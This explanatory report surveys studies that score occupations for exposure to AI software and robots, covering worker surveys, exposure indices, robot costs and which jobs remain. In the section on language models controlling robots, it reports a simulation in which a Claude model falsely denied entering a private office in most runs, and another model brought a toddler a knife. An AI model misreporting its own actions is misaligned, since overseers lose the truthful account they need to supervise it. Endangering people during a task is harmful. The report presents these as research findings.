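The average rating of desire for automation was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. This support was mild, since only about 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more. Another 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69 per cent of the favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work.

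In the interviews, 28 per cent of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 per cent did not trust its accuracy or reliability, 23 per cent feared that it would replace them, and 16 per cent felt that it lacked human qualities. Distrust of its accuracy should fade if the systems improve. The objection that it lacks human qualities might persist, but it was the least common of the three.

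Workers also rated how much human involvement each task needed, on a five-point scale from none to essential. In 45.2 per cent of occupations, the most common answer was the midpoint, an equal partnership between person and machine. Shao and colleagues then asked 52 AI specialists what existing systems could do, with at least two judging each task. The specialists agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their judgements are now well over a year old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

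Employers usually decide whether to automate a task, so a worker's wish to keep it offers little protection unless the worker can refuse or leave. WORKBank is better evidence of where staff will resist automation than of which occupations will last.

### How often AI output meets workers' standards

In a much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers judge actual AI output. They started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and used a language model to pick out the 11,768 where AI might save at least 10 per cent of the time. Another model wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 attempted them. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation graded the responses without being told that a machine had written them.

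The results so far cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings. Graders used a scale of 1 to 9, judging how a manager would see the work:

| Standard | Score | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 7 or more | 60% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 8 or more | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 9 | 27% |

For tasks that take a person ten times as long, an AI model's chance of giving a usable response was only about 6.6 percentage points lower, a far smaller drop than in earlier tests on software and research tasks. Newer models did better on short and long tasks alike. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 to over 70 per cent. If that trend continues, they will produce usable work 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.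 Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

The study covers only what a model can deliver as text, so it might include a mechanic's written report but not the repair. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69 per cent, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8 per cent, but this does not mean mechanics are easier to replace than lawyers. The same limit applies to the rates for personal care, the group that includes hairdressers, at 65.5 per cent, and for food preparation and serving, at 64.8 per cent.

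The test was also easier than real work in some ways, since each example included all the information needed and none required the model to open files or go back and forth with a client. However, responses could not exceed 700 words, and the newest model tested dates from August 2025, so today's systems would probably score higher. The safest conclusion is that written work offers little protection from automation in any occupation, including those whose main tasks are physical.

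### O*NET's own review of AI measures

In June 2026, O*NET published *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a review by Putka, Voss and Lewis of 19 major studies of AI's impact on work. They found that most of the studies rely heavily on O*NET data. Researchers typically rate AI against tasks, skills or job advertisements, then combine the ratings into a score for each occupation. Some studies estimate what AI could do, while others track how people use it.

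Putka and colleagues object that this research ignores nearly a century of work on how to analyse jobs and judge performance. Doing a job well includes helping colleagues and adapting when plans change, but few task lists mention either. Scores based only on tasks may therefore overstate AI's effect on an occupation. The review also finds weaknesses in relying on expert judgement, job advertisements or usage data alone.

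It recommends that O*NET consider developing up to 16 indices. Some would measure whether AI has the knowledge and skills that a job requires, and others whether it could automate or assist with different parts of the work, including cooperation with colleagues. Language models would help keep the indices up to date. The indices would improve on a single score, but none would measure whether customers want AI to do the work.

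### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys includes customers. In the O*NET entry for nurses, 74 per cent of respondents rate dealing with the public as extremely important and 45 per cent work close enough to others to be nearly touching, but no one asked patients whether they would accept a machine or what they would pay to avoid one. Contact with the public is at best a rough proxy for customers' preference for a human, since supermarket cashiers have plenty of it and many shoppers use the self-checkout.

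Occupational surveys miss tacit skill because, as Polanyi argued, people know more than they can tell. O*NET's medicines task for nurses includes watching for side effects, but not how an experienced nurse can tell from the doorway that a patient is getting worse. Workers can add missing tasks to O*NET's list, but only ones they can describe. Dexterity ratings likewise show how much skill an occupation needs, but not what the fingers do.

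Some occupations are too small, too new or too broadly defined for the surveys to describe well. The expert method helps only where enough experts can be found, and O*NET's designers accept that its averages will miss some differences between jobs in different industries. Waiters in luxury restaurants share a code with waiters in ordinary ones, and reality television performers have no category of their own.

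## How occupations are scored for exposure to AI software

Exposure scores depend on judgments about which of an occupation's tasks a machine can do. Since 2013, these judgments have come from machine-learning researchers, members of the public paid small fees, language models, and users of AI products, whose conversations show which tasks they give to the AI. Changing the source of the judgments can move an occupation from one end of the ranking to the other.

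### Judging whole occupations

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gives each of 702 American occupations a probability of computerisation, the chance that computer-controlled equipment could do the job. Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations rather than separate tasks. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not.

They then described each occupation using nine O*NET ratings of things that computers of the time did badly. Three covered handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped positions), two covered creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four covered dealing with people (reading their reactions, persuading them, negotiating with them and caring for them). In a set of slides, Osborne illustrated the handling scale with a telemarketer at the bottom, a boilermaker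 in the middle and a surgeon at the top.

A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier then gave each occupation a probability of automation, based on how closely its nine ratings resembled those of the 70 marked occupations. A job with ratings like a surgeon's therefore gets a low probability. Frey and Osborne counted a probability above 70 per cent as high risk, and occupations above that threshold employed 47 per cent of American workers. This figure counts every worker in an occupation just above the threshold and none in an occupation just below it.

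The classifier also rescored the 70 occupations it had learned from, and its scores sometimes contradicted the researchers' labels. *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a think tank, lists some of these reversals. The researchers had marked transport and storage managers and restaurant servers as safe, but the classifier gave them probabilities of automation of 59 and 94 per cent respectively. The critique also objects to choosing only occupations on which everybody agreed, because that does not remove a mistake that everybody shared.

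The International Labour Organization's brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that experts once expected most creative, social and non-routine cognitive work to stay beyond the reach of automation. They were mistaken about at least writing and analysis, which newer scores put among the most exposed tasks.

In the best-known reply at the time, a 2016 OECD working paper, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. They matched American respondents in the Survey of Adult Skills to the 2013 automation probabilities, estimated how the probability varied with what people said they did at work, and used the result to score each worker separately. Only 9 per cent of American jobs scored above 70 per cent, and the average share across 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent.

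The 2013 estimates gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but Arntz and her colleagues found that about three-quarters of them did group work or had face-to-face contact. When the researchers allowed for such differences within occupations in a 2017 follow-up, and changed nothing else, the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell from 38 to 9 per cent.

Their model was trained on the 2013 probabilities, so it kept the same assumptions about what machines could do. Part of the fall may also be statistical, since estimates from survey answers tend to bunch towards the middle, leaving fewer jobs above a high cut-off. A clerk who meets clients for an hour a day is safe only if the employer cannot give that hour to somebody else.

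### Scoring abilities

The computer scientist Ed Felten and the management researchers Manav Raj and Robert Seamans began publishing a different kind of score in 2018. Their index, in its 2021 form, starts from ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, and from the 52 abilities that O*NET rates for each occupation, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated how closely each application related to each ability. An ability's exposure is the weighted sum of its ten ratings:

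A = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₁₀x₁₀

where x is the relatedness rating for one application and α is that application's weight. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on those it needs most. If oral comprehension has an exposure of 0.9 and arm-hand steadiness 0.1, an occupation that needs comprehension three times as much scores (3 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7. With the needs reversed, it scores 0.3.

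The 2021 index gave all ten applications the same weight. After the release of ChatGPT, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) set the weight to 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine, and left the rest of the method unchanged. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners were near the top of the original ranking. Telemarketers ranked first in the new one, followed by several kinds of university teacher.

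This method is easy to update, but relatedness is an imprecise concept. A crowd worker may correctly judge that language modelling is related to oral comprehension without knowing whether any system performs well enough at it to take a patient's history.

The economist Michael Webb (2020) used patents to measure exposure. He searched the titles of AI patents for verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and counted how often the same pairs appeared in O*NET's task statements. Patents have the advantage of recording actual inventions, but the ILO notes that many never reach the market and that many important AI models have no patent.

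### Labelling every task

*GPTs are GPTs* (Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, 2023) supplied the most widely used scores. Raters gave every O*NET task one of three labels. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, called β, is the average of its task scores.

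Human raters and the language model GPT-4 each labelled the tasks, and Schaal describes their results as surprisingly similar. About 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

The labels reflect what language models could do in early 2023. AI agents now include the extra software that many tasks needed then, so β probably understates today's exposure. Because the test is about speed, a score of 1 could mean either that AI can do the work itself or that it helps people do it faster.

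Schaal kept the procedure but changed the question, hoping for a score that would last longer. The index rates each task from 0 to 2 on variation between people, digital data, tacit knowledge, and whether the human brain handles the task more efficiently than a neural network. A higher rating on any of the four scales means the task is easier to automate. The task's score is the average of the four ratings, so ratings of 2, 2, 1 and 1 give 1.5. Core tasks count double in the occupation's average.

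OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rating. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers had the highest exposure scores, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters had the lowest. The high score for graphic designers contrasts with research from 2013, which treated originality as lowering an occupation's risk.

Pharmacy technicians also made the top five, apparently because Gemini gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title. Gemini could also rate only about 60 per cent of the tasks. The instructions to the models may have skewed the ranking too, since they used debugging software as an example of a task with plentiful data. Tacit knowledge tended to push scores in the opposite direction from the other three factors, so a different weighting would produce a different order.

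### Adding real use

All the scores described so far are judgements about what AI could do. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", which combines Eloundou's labels with records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if its label is above 0 and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. It gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if a person is working with the model. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each takes.

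Here is the calculation for an imaginary salon receptionist with five tasks:

| Invented task | Share of time | Eloundou label | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering clients' written questions | 20% | 1 | Automated |
| Writing promotional messages | 10% | 1 | With a person |
| Booking appointments in the salon's system | 20% | 0.5 | Too little to count |
| Greeting clients and looking after them | 40% | 0 | None |
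| Tidying the front desk | 10% | 0 | None |

The plain average of the labels is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5. Weighting by time lowers it to

0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

because the receptionist spends so much of the day with clients. Observed exposure is lower still:

0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

The same five tasks give the receptionist an exposure score of 50, 40 or 25 per cent, depending on the weights and on whether the score accounts for actual use.

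Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers score 67 per cent. Thirty per cent of American workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. A zero means that their tasks appeared too rarely in the data to meet the minimum, so some of these workers may well use AI occasionally.

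Claude use mostly matches the theoretical labels. Tasks labelled 1 account for 68 per cent of use and tasks labelled 0 for only 3 per cent. Some tasks labelled 1 do not appear in the usage data. For example, Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed up authorising drug refills and passing the details to pharmacies, but it has not seen Claude do this.

A task with a label of 0 cannot count toward the measure however often people bring it to Claude, so the measure's two parts are not separate pieces of evidence. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, makes this point about a similar hybrid score. Because the score is partly based on theory, it cannot be independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. Claude's customers also use it heavily for coding, which helps to put programmers at the top.

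### Two official measures

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, compares what an occupation requires in nine areas of capability, some cognitive, some social and some physical, with what current AI can do in each. A small "capability gap" between the two means high exposure. The gaps are smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, and largest in occupations that require judgement in context, an understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility.

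Dealing with people therefore still lowers exposure, as it did in the 2013 model, but originality no longer stands out as a protection. The nine areas include physical ones, so some occupations are exposed mainly because of robotics and machine vision. This makes the OECD measure broader than a software score and harder to compare with one.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Employment Projections* (2026) on 27 August, along with new categories that sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure to AI. The bureau had already used Felten's scores, and later Eloundou's, to choose which occupations to study for the effects of generative AI. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the new ranking draws on five outside measures. Felten's, Eloundou's and one by the economist Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues are theoretical. The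 other two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that 206 occupations are in the very high exposure category. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisers as examples, and lists firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners in the low category. A low rating means that language models are a poor match for the occupation's tasks and that people have rarely used them for those tasks.

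The categories rank occupations against one another, so "very high" doesn't correspond to any fixed share of tasks, and the categories would stay the same if AI improved equally at everything. They also don't distinguish automation from augmentation. The bureau warns against reading them as forecasts, and its own projections show why. It expects employment by 2035 to fall by 5 per cent for customer service representatives and to rise by nearly 4 per cent for web developers.

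Averaging five measures makes the ranking less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them, such as programmers' heavy use of Claude, but it does less to reduce errors they share. Most exposure research relies on O*NET data, and the bureau notes that the underlying measures generally treat tasks as independent. If the rest of a job depends on one bottleneck task, the average will not show it.

### Where the scores agree

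Scores from the language-model era largely agree with one another. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine language models to rate exposure and compared their rankings with earlier ones on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.80 for Felten's 2021 index, 0.76 for Eloundou's human labels and 0.75 for the labels from GPT-4. It was 0.31 for Webb's AI patents and −0.47 for his measure of exposure to robots, which means that occupations more exposed to AI software tend to be less exposed to robots.

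Much of that agreement comes from the easy distinction between physical and other work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three language models score O*NET tasks for how readily AI could learn them, with tasks identified as physical scored zero. The correlation with Eloundou's β was about 0.92 overall, but only 0.38 to 0.43 among the remaining tasks. Some drop was inevitable, because correlations shrink when the range of cases narrows. Still, the scores are much better at separating roofers from accountants than at ranking accountants against lawyers.

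The older measures disagree more sharply, most clearly on pay. The ILO brief reports a correlation with wages of −0.56 for the 2013 probabilities, which put low-paid work most at risk. The correlation is +0.54 for the first version of Felten's index and +0.42 for Eloundou's labels. In the 2013 model, a well-paid analyst had a lower risk because the job requires persuading and negotiating. The newer measures give the same job a higher exposure score because it consists largely of reading and writing, which language models do well.

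Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's, but it is negatively related to both the 2013 probabilities and Felten's 2021 index once the other measures are held constant. Researchers can check whether a finding depends on the choice of score by repeating the analysis with several scores. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, did this in *AI and Jobs* (2025) with five measures from four papers.

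Nearly all of these scores describe American jobs, and they apply less well to poorer countries. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks separately for 124 economies by whether automation of any kind, not only AI, was economically credible there. The exposed share ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of the classifications were "exposed" by the American standard but not by the local one. The ranking of occupations also changed, with a typical correlation with the American ranking of 0.95 in rich countries and 0.76 in poor ones.

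### Language models as raters

Language models now do much of the rating, and agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy if they learned from similar text and make similar mistakes. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) checked the models against people. They took 4,501 of the worker ratings Mertens and colleagues had collected and had language models grade the same answers in 33 set-ups, each pairing a model with a way of asking.

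The models ranked answers modestly better than chance. When a worker had graded one answer above another, the median set-up agreed about 63 per cent of the time and the best about 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple formula that used only the words in each answer, and not the occupation it was for, agreed 64 per cent of the time.

Workers judged 61.1 per cent of the answers usable without edits, but the models' figures ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3, which gave nearly everything the same grade. Workers rated most answers usable in 68.7 per cent of occupations, while Opus did so in 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS graded only 0.12 points too high on average on the nine-point scale, yet it passed 78.4 per cent of the answers because so many of its grades were close to the pass mark.

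Lyu and Thompson were able to correct the average by adjusting the models' grades to match a sample of workers' grades. But the adjusted grades still explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variation between individual workers' ratings, and a constant that didn't use the models' grades estimated the overall share of usable answers about as well as they did. Anyone who wants to estimate that share therefore has to ask workers, and the models' grades then add little.

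Only one worker graded each answer, so a disagreement could be the worker's error or the model's. When Lyu and Thompson split the grades for each occupation in half, the two halves hardly agreed. The comparisons between occupations are therefore much less reliable than the overall shares.

Grading an answer also differs from labelling a task as exposed, so the audit is not a direct test of Eloundou's or Schaal's labels. But something similar happens with exposure scores. The three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* each gave zero to about 43 per cent of tasks, but on the rest GLM-5.3 averaged 59.6 out of 100 while the other two averaged 52. Eloundou and her colleagues could compare GPT-4's labels with people's, but Schaal had no human raters and says that they would have made the index more credible. Until somebody makes that comparison, a rank such as "very high" is safer than a figure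 for the share of jobs or tasks that AI could do, because that share could change a great deal with a different rater.

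## What robots can do, what they cost, and which jobs remain

Hands-on occupations score low for software exposure largely because language models can't do physical work, so those scores don't measure whether robots could do the job of a roofer or a nurse. Two research teams published robot exposure scores in the autumn of 2026. Both rate driving as highly exposed. One team also ranks repair work near the top for exposure, while the other finds it mostly beyond today's robots, because they treat dexterity in nearly opposite ways.

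### Why handling things is hard

Lifting an object between two fingers means pressing hard enough that it does not slip and gently enough that it does not break. Each finger has to press with a force of at least

N = mg / 2μ

where mg is the object's weight and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the fingers grip its surface. A ripe 200-gram tomato weighs about 2 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with 2 newtons. If the tomato is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each must press with 5, and if the skin bruises at 4 newtons, pinching no longer works. A person feels the tomato start to slide and cups a palm under it. A robot needs touch sensors to notice, because its own fingers usually hide the point of contact from its cameras.

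Using tools requires a robot to control how hard it pushes. Many factory arms move to programmed positions and push back against anything that shifts them. Suppose such an arm has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and a pipe sits 5 millimetres closer than the program assumes. The arm presses on the pipe with 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram object. An arm twenty times softer would press with 2.5 newtons, but it would also sag by two centimetres under a one-kilogram tool. A force-controlled robot avoids this trade-off by measuring how hard it is pressing and correcting itself many times a second. It still needs a target force, and for a plumber loosening corroded joints, the right force changes from one joint to the next.

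Soft objects are harder still for robots to handle. Six numbers are enough to describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but no short list describes a bath towel or a bundle of cables, which can fold in countless ways and change shape when a robot touches them. Living things also move by themselves. A nurse turning a frail patient has to respond to a flinch, and a mistake may break a bone, whereas a warehouse robot that drops a parcel can usually pick it up again.

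The more steps a job has, the more likely a robot is to fail. A robot that completes each step of a twenty-step job 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover when a step goes wrong, finishes the job 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it finishes 36 per cent of the time. Factories keep the success rate high by delivering the same part to the same spot all day, but an electrician rewiring an old house may find something different behind every socket. Epoch AI therefore assessed robots on how often they succeed, their speed, their cost and how well they cope with new objects and places, none of which can be judged from a video of one robot folding one shirt.

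### How much work robots can do

Anthropic's robot study, by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, counts as a robot any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts. A self-driving taxi qualifies, but a power drill does not, because a person has to guide it. The researchers gave each physical task in O*NET one of four grades:

1. Robots cannot do it.
2. Robots can do it only in a place built for them, such as an assembly line.
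3. Robots can do it in a fairly orderly place, such as a warehouse where people also work.
4. Robots can do it in an unstructured place, such as a city street.

They then weighted the tasks by the time each takes and by the number of people in the occupation. According to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, physical tasks take up 46 per cent of American working hours, and robots can do 74 per cent of that work in at least one kind of setting. All working hours therefore divide as follows:

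| Kind of work | Share of US working hours |
|---|---|
| Not physical | 54% |
| Physical, and robots cannot do it anywhere | 12% |
| Physical, and robots can do it in some setting | 34% |

Most of the 34 per cent is work that robots can do only in limited settings. A firm may have to rebuild the workplace before using them, which it can plan for in a new warehouse but not in a hospital or a customer's kitchen.

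Driving and warehouse jobs have the highest robot exposure. Nursing and general repair have low exposure because the handling is too difficult for today's robots to do much of the work, even in highly controlled surroundings.

Robots and language models mostly do different work. Anthropic estimates that 80 per cent of working time goes to tasks exposed to one or the other, with language models alone accounting for 46 points of that. The other 20 per cent is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Physical work that robots cannot do makes up only 12 per cent of hours, so at least 8 of the 20 points must be non-physical work.

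The physical part is shrinking because each year robots become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, halving the 12 per cent would take about 34 years. But the estimate is based on decades in which robots learned skills one at a time, and it would be obsolete if a robot could apply one skill to many objects.

The researchers used Claude, a language model, to assess job content, working time, robots' abilities and costs, according to 中村 (2026) in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese article on the study. In some cases they inferred what robots could do from examples of similar work. The figures are estimates, not workplace measurements. Lyu and Thompson compared language models' grades with workers' and found that the models were better at ranking than at judging levels, so the order of the occupations is probably more reliable than the 74 per cent.

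### What a robot costs

People are still cheaper than robots for about 99 per cent of the working hours that robots could cover, so robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of all working time.

Anthropic estimated the yearly cost of getting as much work from robots as from a person. 中村 explains that this includes buying and installing the robot, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Robots can do 97 per cent of packers' work, and 최 lists packing among the occupations where they are competitive on cost by this measure.

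Fully automating a welder's job would cost about five times as much as employing the welder, although robots have welded car bodies for decades. Robots equipped with cameras and AI can make the weld, but a person or another machine must also move the large parts into position, climb ladders and inspect the result. These surrounding tasks are the bottleneck and account for most of the expense. A workshop can still buy just the welding arm and keep people for the rest.

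Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to reach 10 per cent in 40 years if robot prices keep falling by about 3 per cent a year, as they have in the past. A robot would then cost about 30 per cent of today's price (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). A 20 per cent fall in price, which would take about seven years, would raise the share only from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent.

If prices have to fall by 70 per cent before robots are cheaper than people for a tenth of the work, Claude's cost estimates would have to be more than three times too high for the true share to be 10 per cent today. The exact figure of 0.3 per cent is doubtful, but the finding that robots are rarely cheaper than people should hold even if the estimates are far off.

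The forecast is much more fragile. If a robot costs c times as much as a worker and its cost falls by a fraction d each year, the two cost the same after

t = ln c / −ln(1 − d)

years. For the welder, c is 5. At 3 per cent a year, the costs meet after 53 years. At 10 per cent, they meet after 15. The study holds wages constant, but if wages rose by 1 per cent a year while robot costs fell by 3, the wait would drop from 53 years to about 40. Anthropic also ran scenarios with faster progress, because mass production and better software could both speed up the decline. Robots are unlikely to become cheaper as quickly as AI software has, since a company can copy a program for almost nothing but has to build, install and maintain each robot.

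Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. In a Fortune commentary, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich (2026) shows that these estimates measure different things. The $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the machine. JPMorgan's estimate is $10 to $12. Figures above $35 come from early deployments, where robots stand idle for long periods and need a lot of supervision.

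The best public cost figures come from a regulatory filing by Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid warehouse robot called Digit. Agility expects its next model to cost about $400,000 over a five-year life, or $80,000 a year. That is $40 an hour if the robot works one shift (2,000 hours a year) and about $20 if it works two. Agility puts the full cost of a warehouse worker at $30 an hour, so the robot is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year.

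That calculation assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. JPMorgan estimates that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids. If the same were true of Digit, break-even would double to about 5,300 hours a year, or more than fourteen hours every day. A busy warehouse might keep a robot working that long, but a boiler-repair robot could hardly work those hours, because few customers want repairs at night. Work that comes in short bursts or only in the daytime is therefore harder to automate profitably than the same work done around the clock.

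Agility has an interest in making its next robot look cheap, and it has few robots in use so far. Its Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as many as 32 people work in a year. In 2025, Agility had sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million.

### An index built on abilities

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026), a working paper from MIT and New York University, presents an index that links robots to O*NET's 52 abilities. Seamans also helped create the software index that links AI applications to the same abilities.

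The researchers used Google's Gemini to extract 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and government documents. These capabilities include grasping, handling soft objects, moving over ground and physically assisting people. The researchers then had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate from 0 to 4 how closely each capability relates to each human ability. The model rated each pair 20 times, five each in the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. The researchers averaged these ratings and divided by four to get a score from 0 to 1.

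Adding up an ability's 16 ratings gives its relatedness to robotics, R. An occupation's raw score is

Σ (R × I × L) / Σ (I × L)

where the sums run over all the abilities, I is O*NET's importance rating for the ability divided by 5, and L is its level rating divided by 7. Suppose an occupation needs only two abilities, manual dexterity with an R of 9 and oral expression with an R of 3. If I × L is 0.4 for dexterity and 0.2 for speaking, the score is (9 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 7. If the weights are the other way round, it is 5. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the average occupation scores 0 and a score of 1 lies one standard deviation above it.

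Pile-driver operators ranked first among the 774 occupations, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand. Heavy truck drivers ranked seventh and airline pilots fourteenth. Most of the lowest-ranked occupations were university teaching jobs.

Hand sewing ranks third because it depends on finger dexterity, which is closely related to what robotics researchers are trying to build. The method gives such occupations a high score whether or not any robot can do the work. Hand sewing combines soft cloth with fine finger movements, two of the hardest things for robots to handle. In 2013, Frey and Osborne used the same O*NET rating for finger dexterity as a sign that an occupation was safe from automation.

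The treatment of dexterity also explains why Sartor and colleagues' scores differ from Anthropic's. Sartor and colleagues give installation and repair an average score of 0.92, the fifth highest of 22 job families. Anthropic's researchers checked whether robots had been shown to do each task, and general repair scored low. Their index rates robots as they are now, while the other rates them as their makers hope they will be. An occupation that scores low on Anthropic's index and high on the other is protected mainly by robots' current lack of dexterity, and would lose that protection if robots learned to handle unfamiliar objects.

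Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound because it ignores whether current robots work, what they cost and whether the law allows them. They also warn against treating it as more than a ranking. When they compared the model's relatedness ratings with a survey of people, the order was similar but the levels did not match.

When capabilities were removed one at a time to test the ranking, physical assistance to people had the largest effect, moving the average occupation by 2.5 percentile points. Touch and force sensing had the smallest, at 0.4 points. Touch matters far more than that in practice, but the index treats capabilities as separate and cannot represent a task that needs several at once. For example, a robot that could grasp a wet tomato but not feel it slipping would drop it, but would lose very little of its score.

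Scores are higher in occupations with lower pay, lower educational requirements and less need for creative abilities. Employers can therefore often hire people relatively cheaply for the work that most resembles what robots may learn to do.

### Language models at the controls

Better software could improve robots faster than expected from the old price trend. Language models that also understand images can now plan a robot's actions without special training. Bhamidipaty and colleagues list several recent successes, including a Google model that taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a bean bag tossing game, and a route that Claude planned for a Mars rover. Neither task involved delicate contact with soft or living things.

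In their own simulations, Claude models controlled a robot in six everyday situations. One model understood its surroundings so poorly that it brought a toddler a knife. Another problem was false reports. In one scenario, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had. Real robots would probably do this much less often, but an employer who leaves a robot alone in a house or on a hospital ward needs a truthful account of what it did. If the robot can't be relied on to give one, somebody has to watch it, and supervision is already part of the cost.

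None of the tasks in Anthropic's robot-dog experiment required Claude to design low-level control, the hardest part of robotics, which sets how the motors in a leg or finger respond from moment to moment. Progress at planning a job is therefore weak evidence of progress at physical handling, the skill robots lack for plumbing and nursing.

### Which jobs remain

One exposure score is not enough to show how vulnerable an occupation is to automation. Telemarketers rank 772nd of 774 for exposure on the MIT and New York University robot index, but first on the 2023 index of language modelling. Selling by telephone involves no manual work for robots to take over, but it consists almost entirely of talking, which software can do.

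The same reversal holds across the whole economy. Sartor and colleagues compared their robot scores with the 2023 software scores for 682 occupations. Among the 22 job families, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.93, so the families least exposed to one technology tend to be the most exposed to the other. Construction, for example, is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models.

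The table gives both scores for a range of occupations. Each score is an average for the job family, so electricians, plumbers and roofers have the same two scores. Zero is the average for all occupations, and a positive score means above-average exposure. The last column is a judgement about what keeps the work from being automated and is not part of either index.

| Occupation | Job family | Software score | Robot score | What protects it |
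|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare workers | Personal care | −0.34 | −0.06 | Parents' trust; handling small children safely |
| Nursing assistants | Healthcare support | −0.36 | 0.00 | Lifting and washing frail people |
| Registered nurses | Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 | Physical care; licensing; responsibility for patients |
| Athletes | Arts, sport and media | 0.20 | −0.45 | Spectators want to watch people |
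| Firefighters | Protective services | −0.33 | 0.34 | Dangerous places that differ every time |
| Tree pruners | Buildings and grounds | −1.12 | 0.69 | Climbing; irregular branches |
| General repair workers | Installation and repair | −0.84 | 0.92 | Dexterity; every fault is different |
| Electricians | Construction | −1.33 | 1.12 | Dexterity in cramped spaces; licensing |
| Plumbers | Construction | −1.33 | 1.12 | Force control; old and varied pipework |
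| Roofers | Construction | −1.33 | 1.12 | Moving and working on slopes; robots' cost |
| Schoolteachers | Education | 1.02 | −1.45 | Managing a class; responsibility for children |
| Clergy | Community and social service | 0.89 | −1.04 | Believers want a person |
| Judges | Legal | 1.39 | −1.43 | Law; the view that a person should judge |
| Telemarketers | Sales | 0.62 | −1.00 | Very little |

Only two of the 22 families, personal care and healthcare support, score no higher than average on both measures. Four more stay close to average on the higher of their two scores, a rough guide to each family's weaker side: healthcare practitioners, arts and media, food service, and protective services. Most of these families, including those of hairdressers and waiters, combine physical work with dealing with people, so neither a robot nor a language model can do the whole job.

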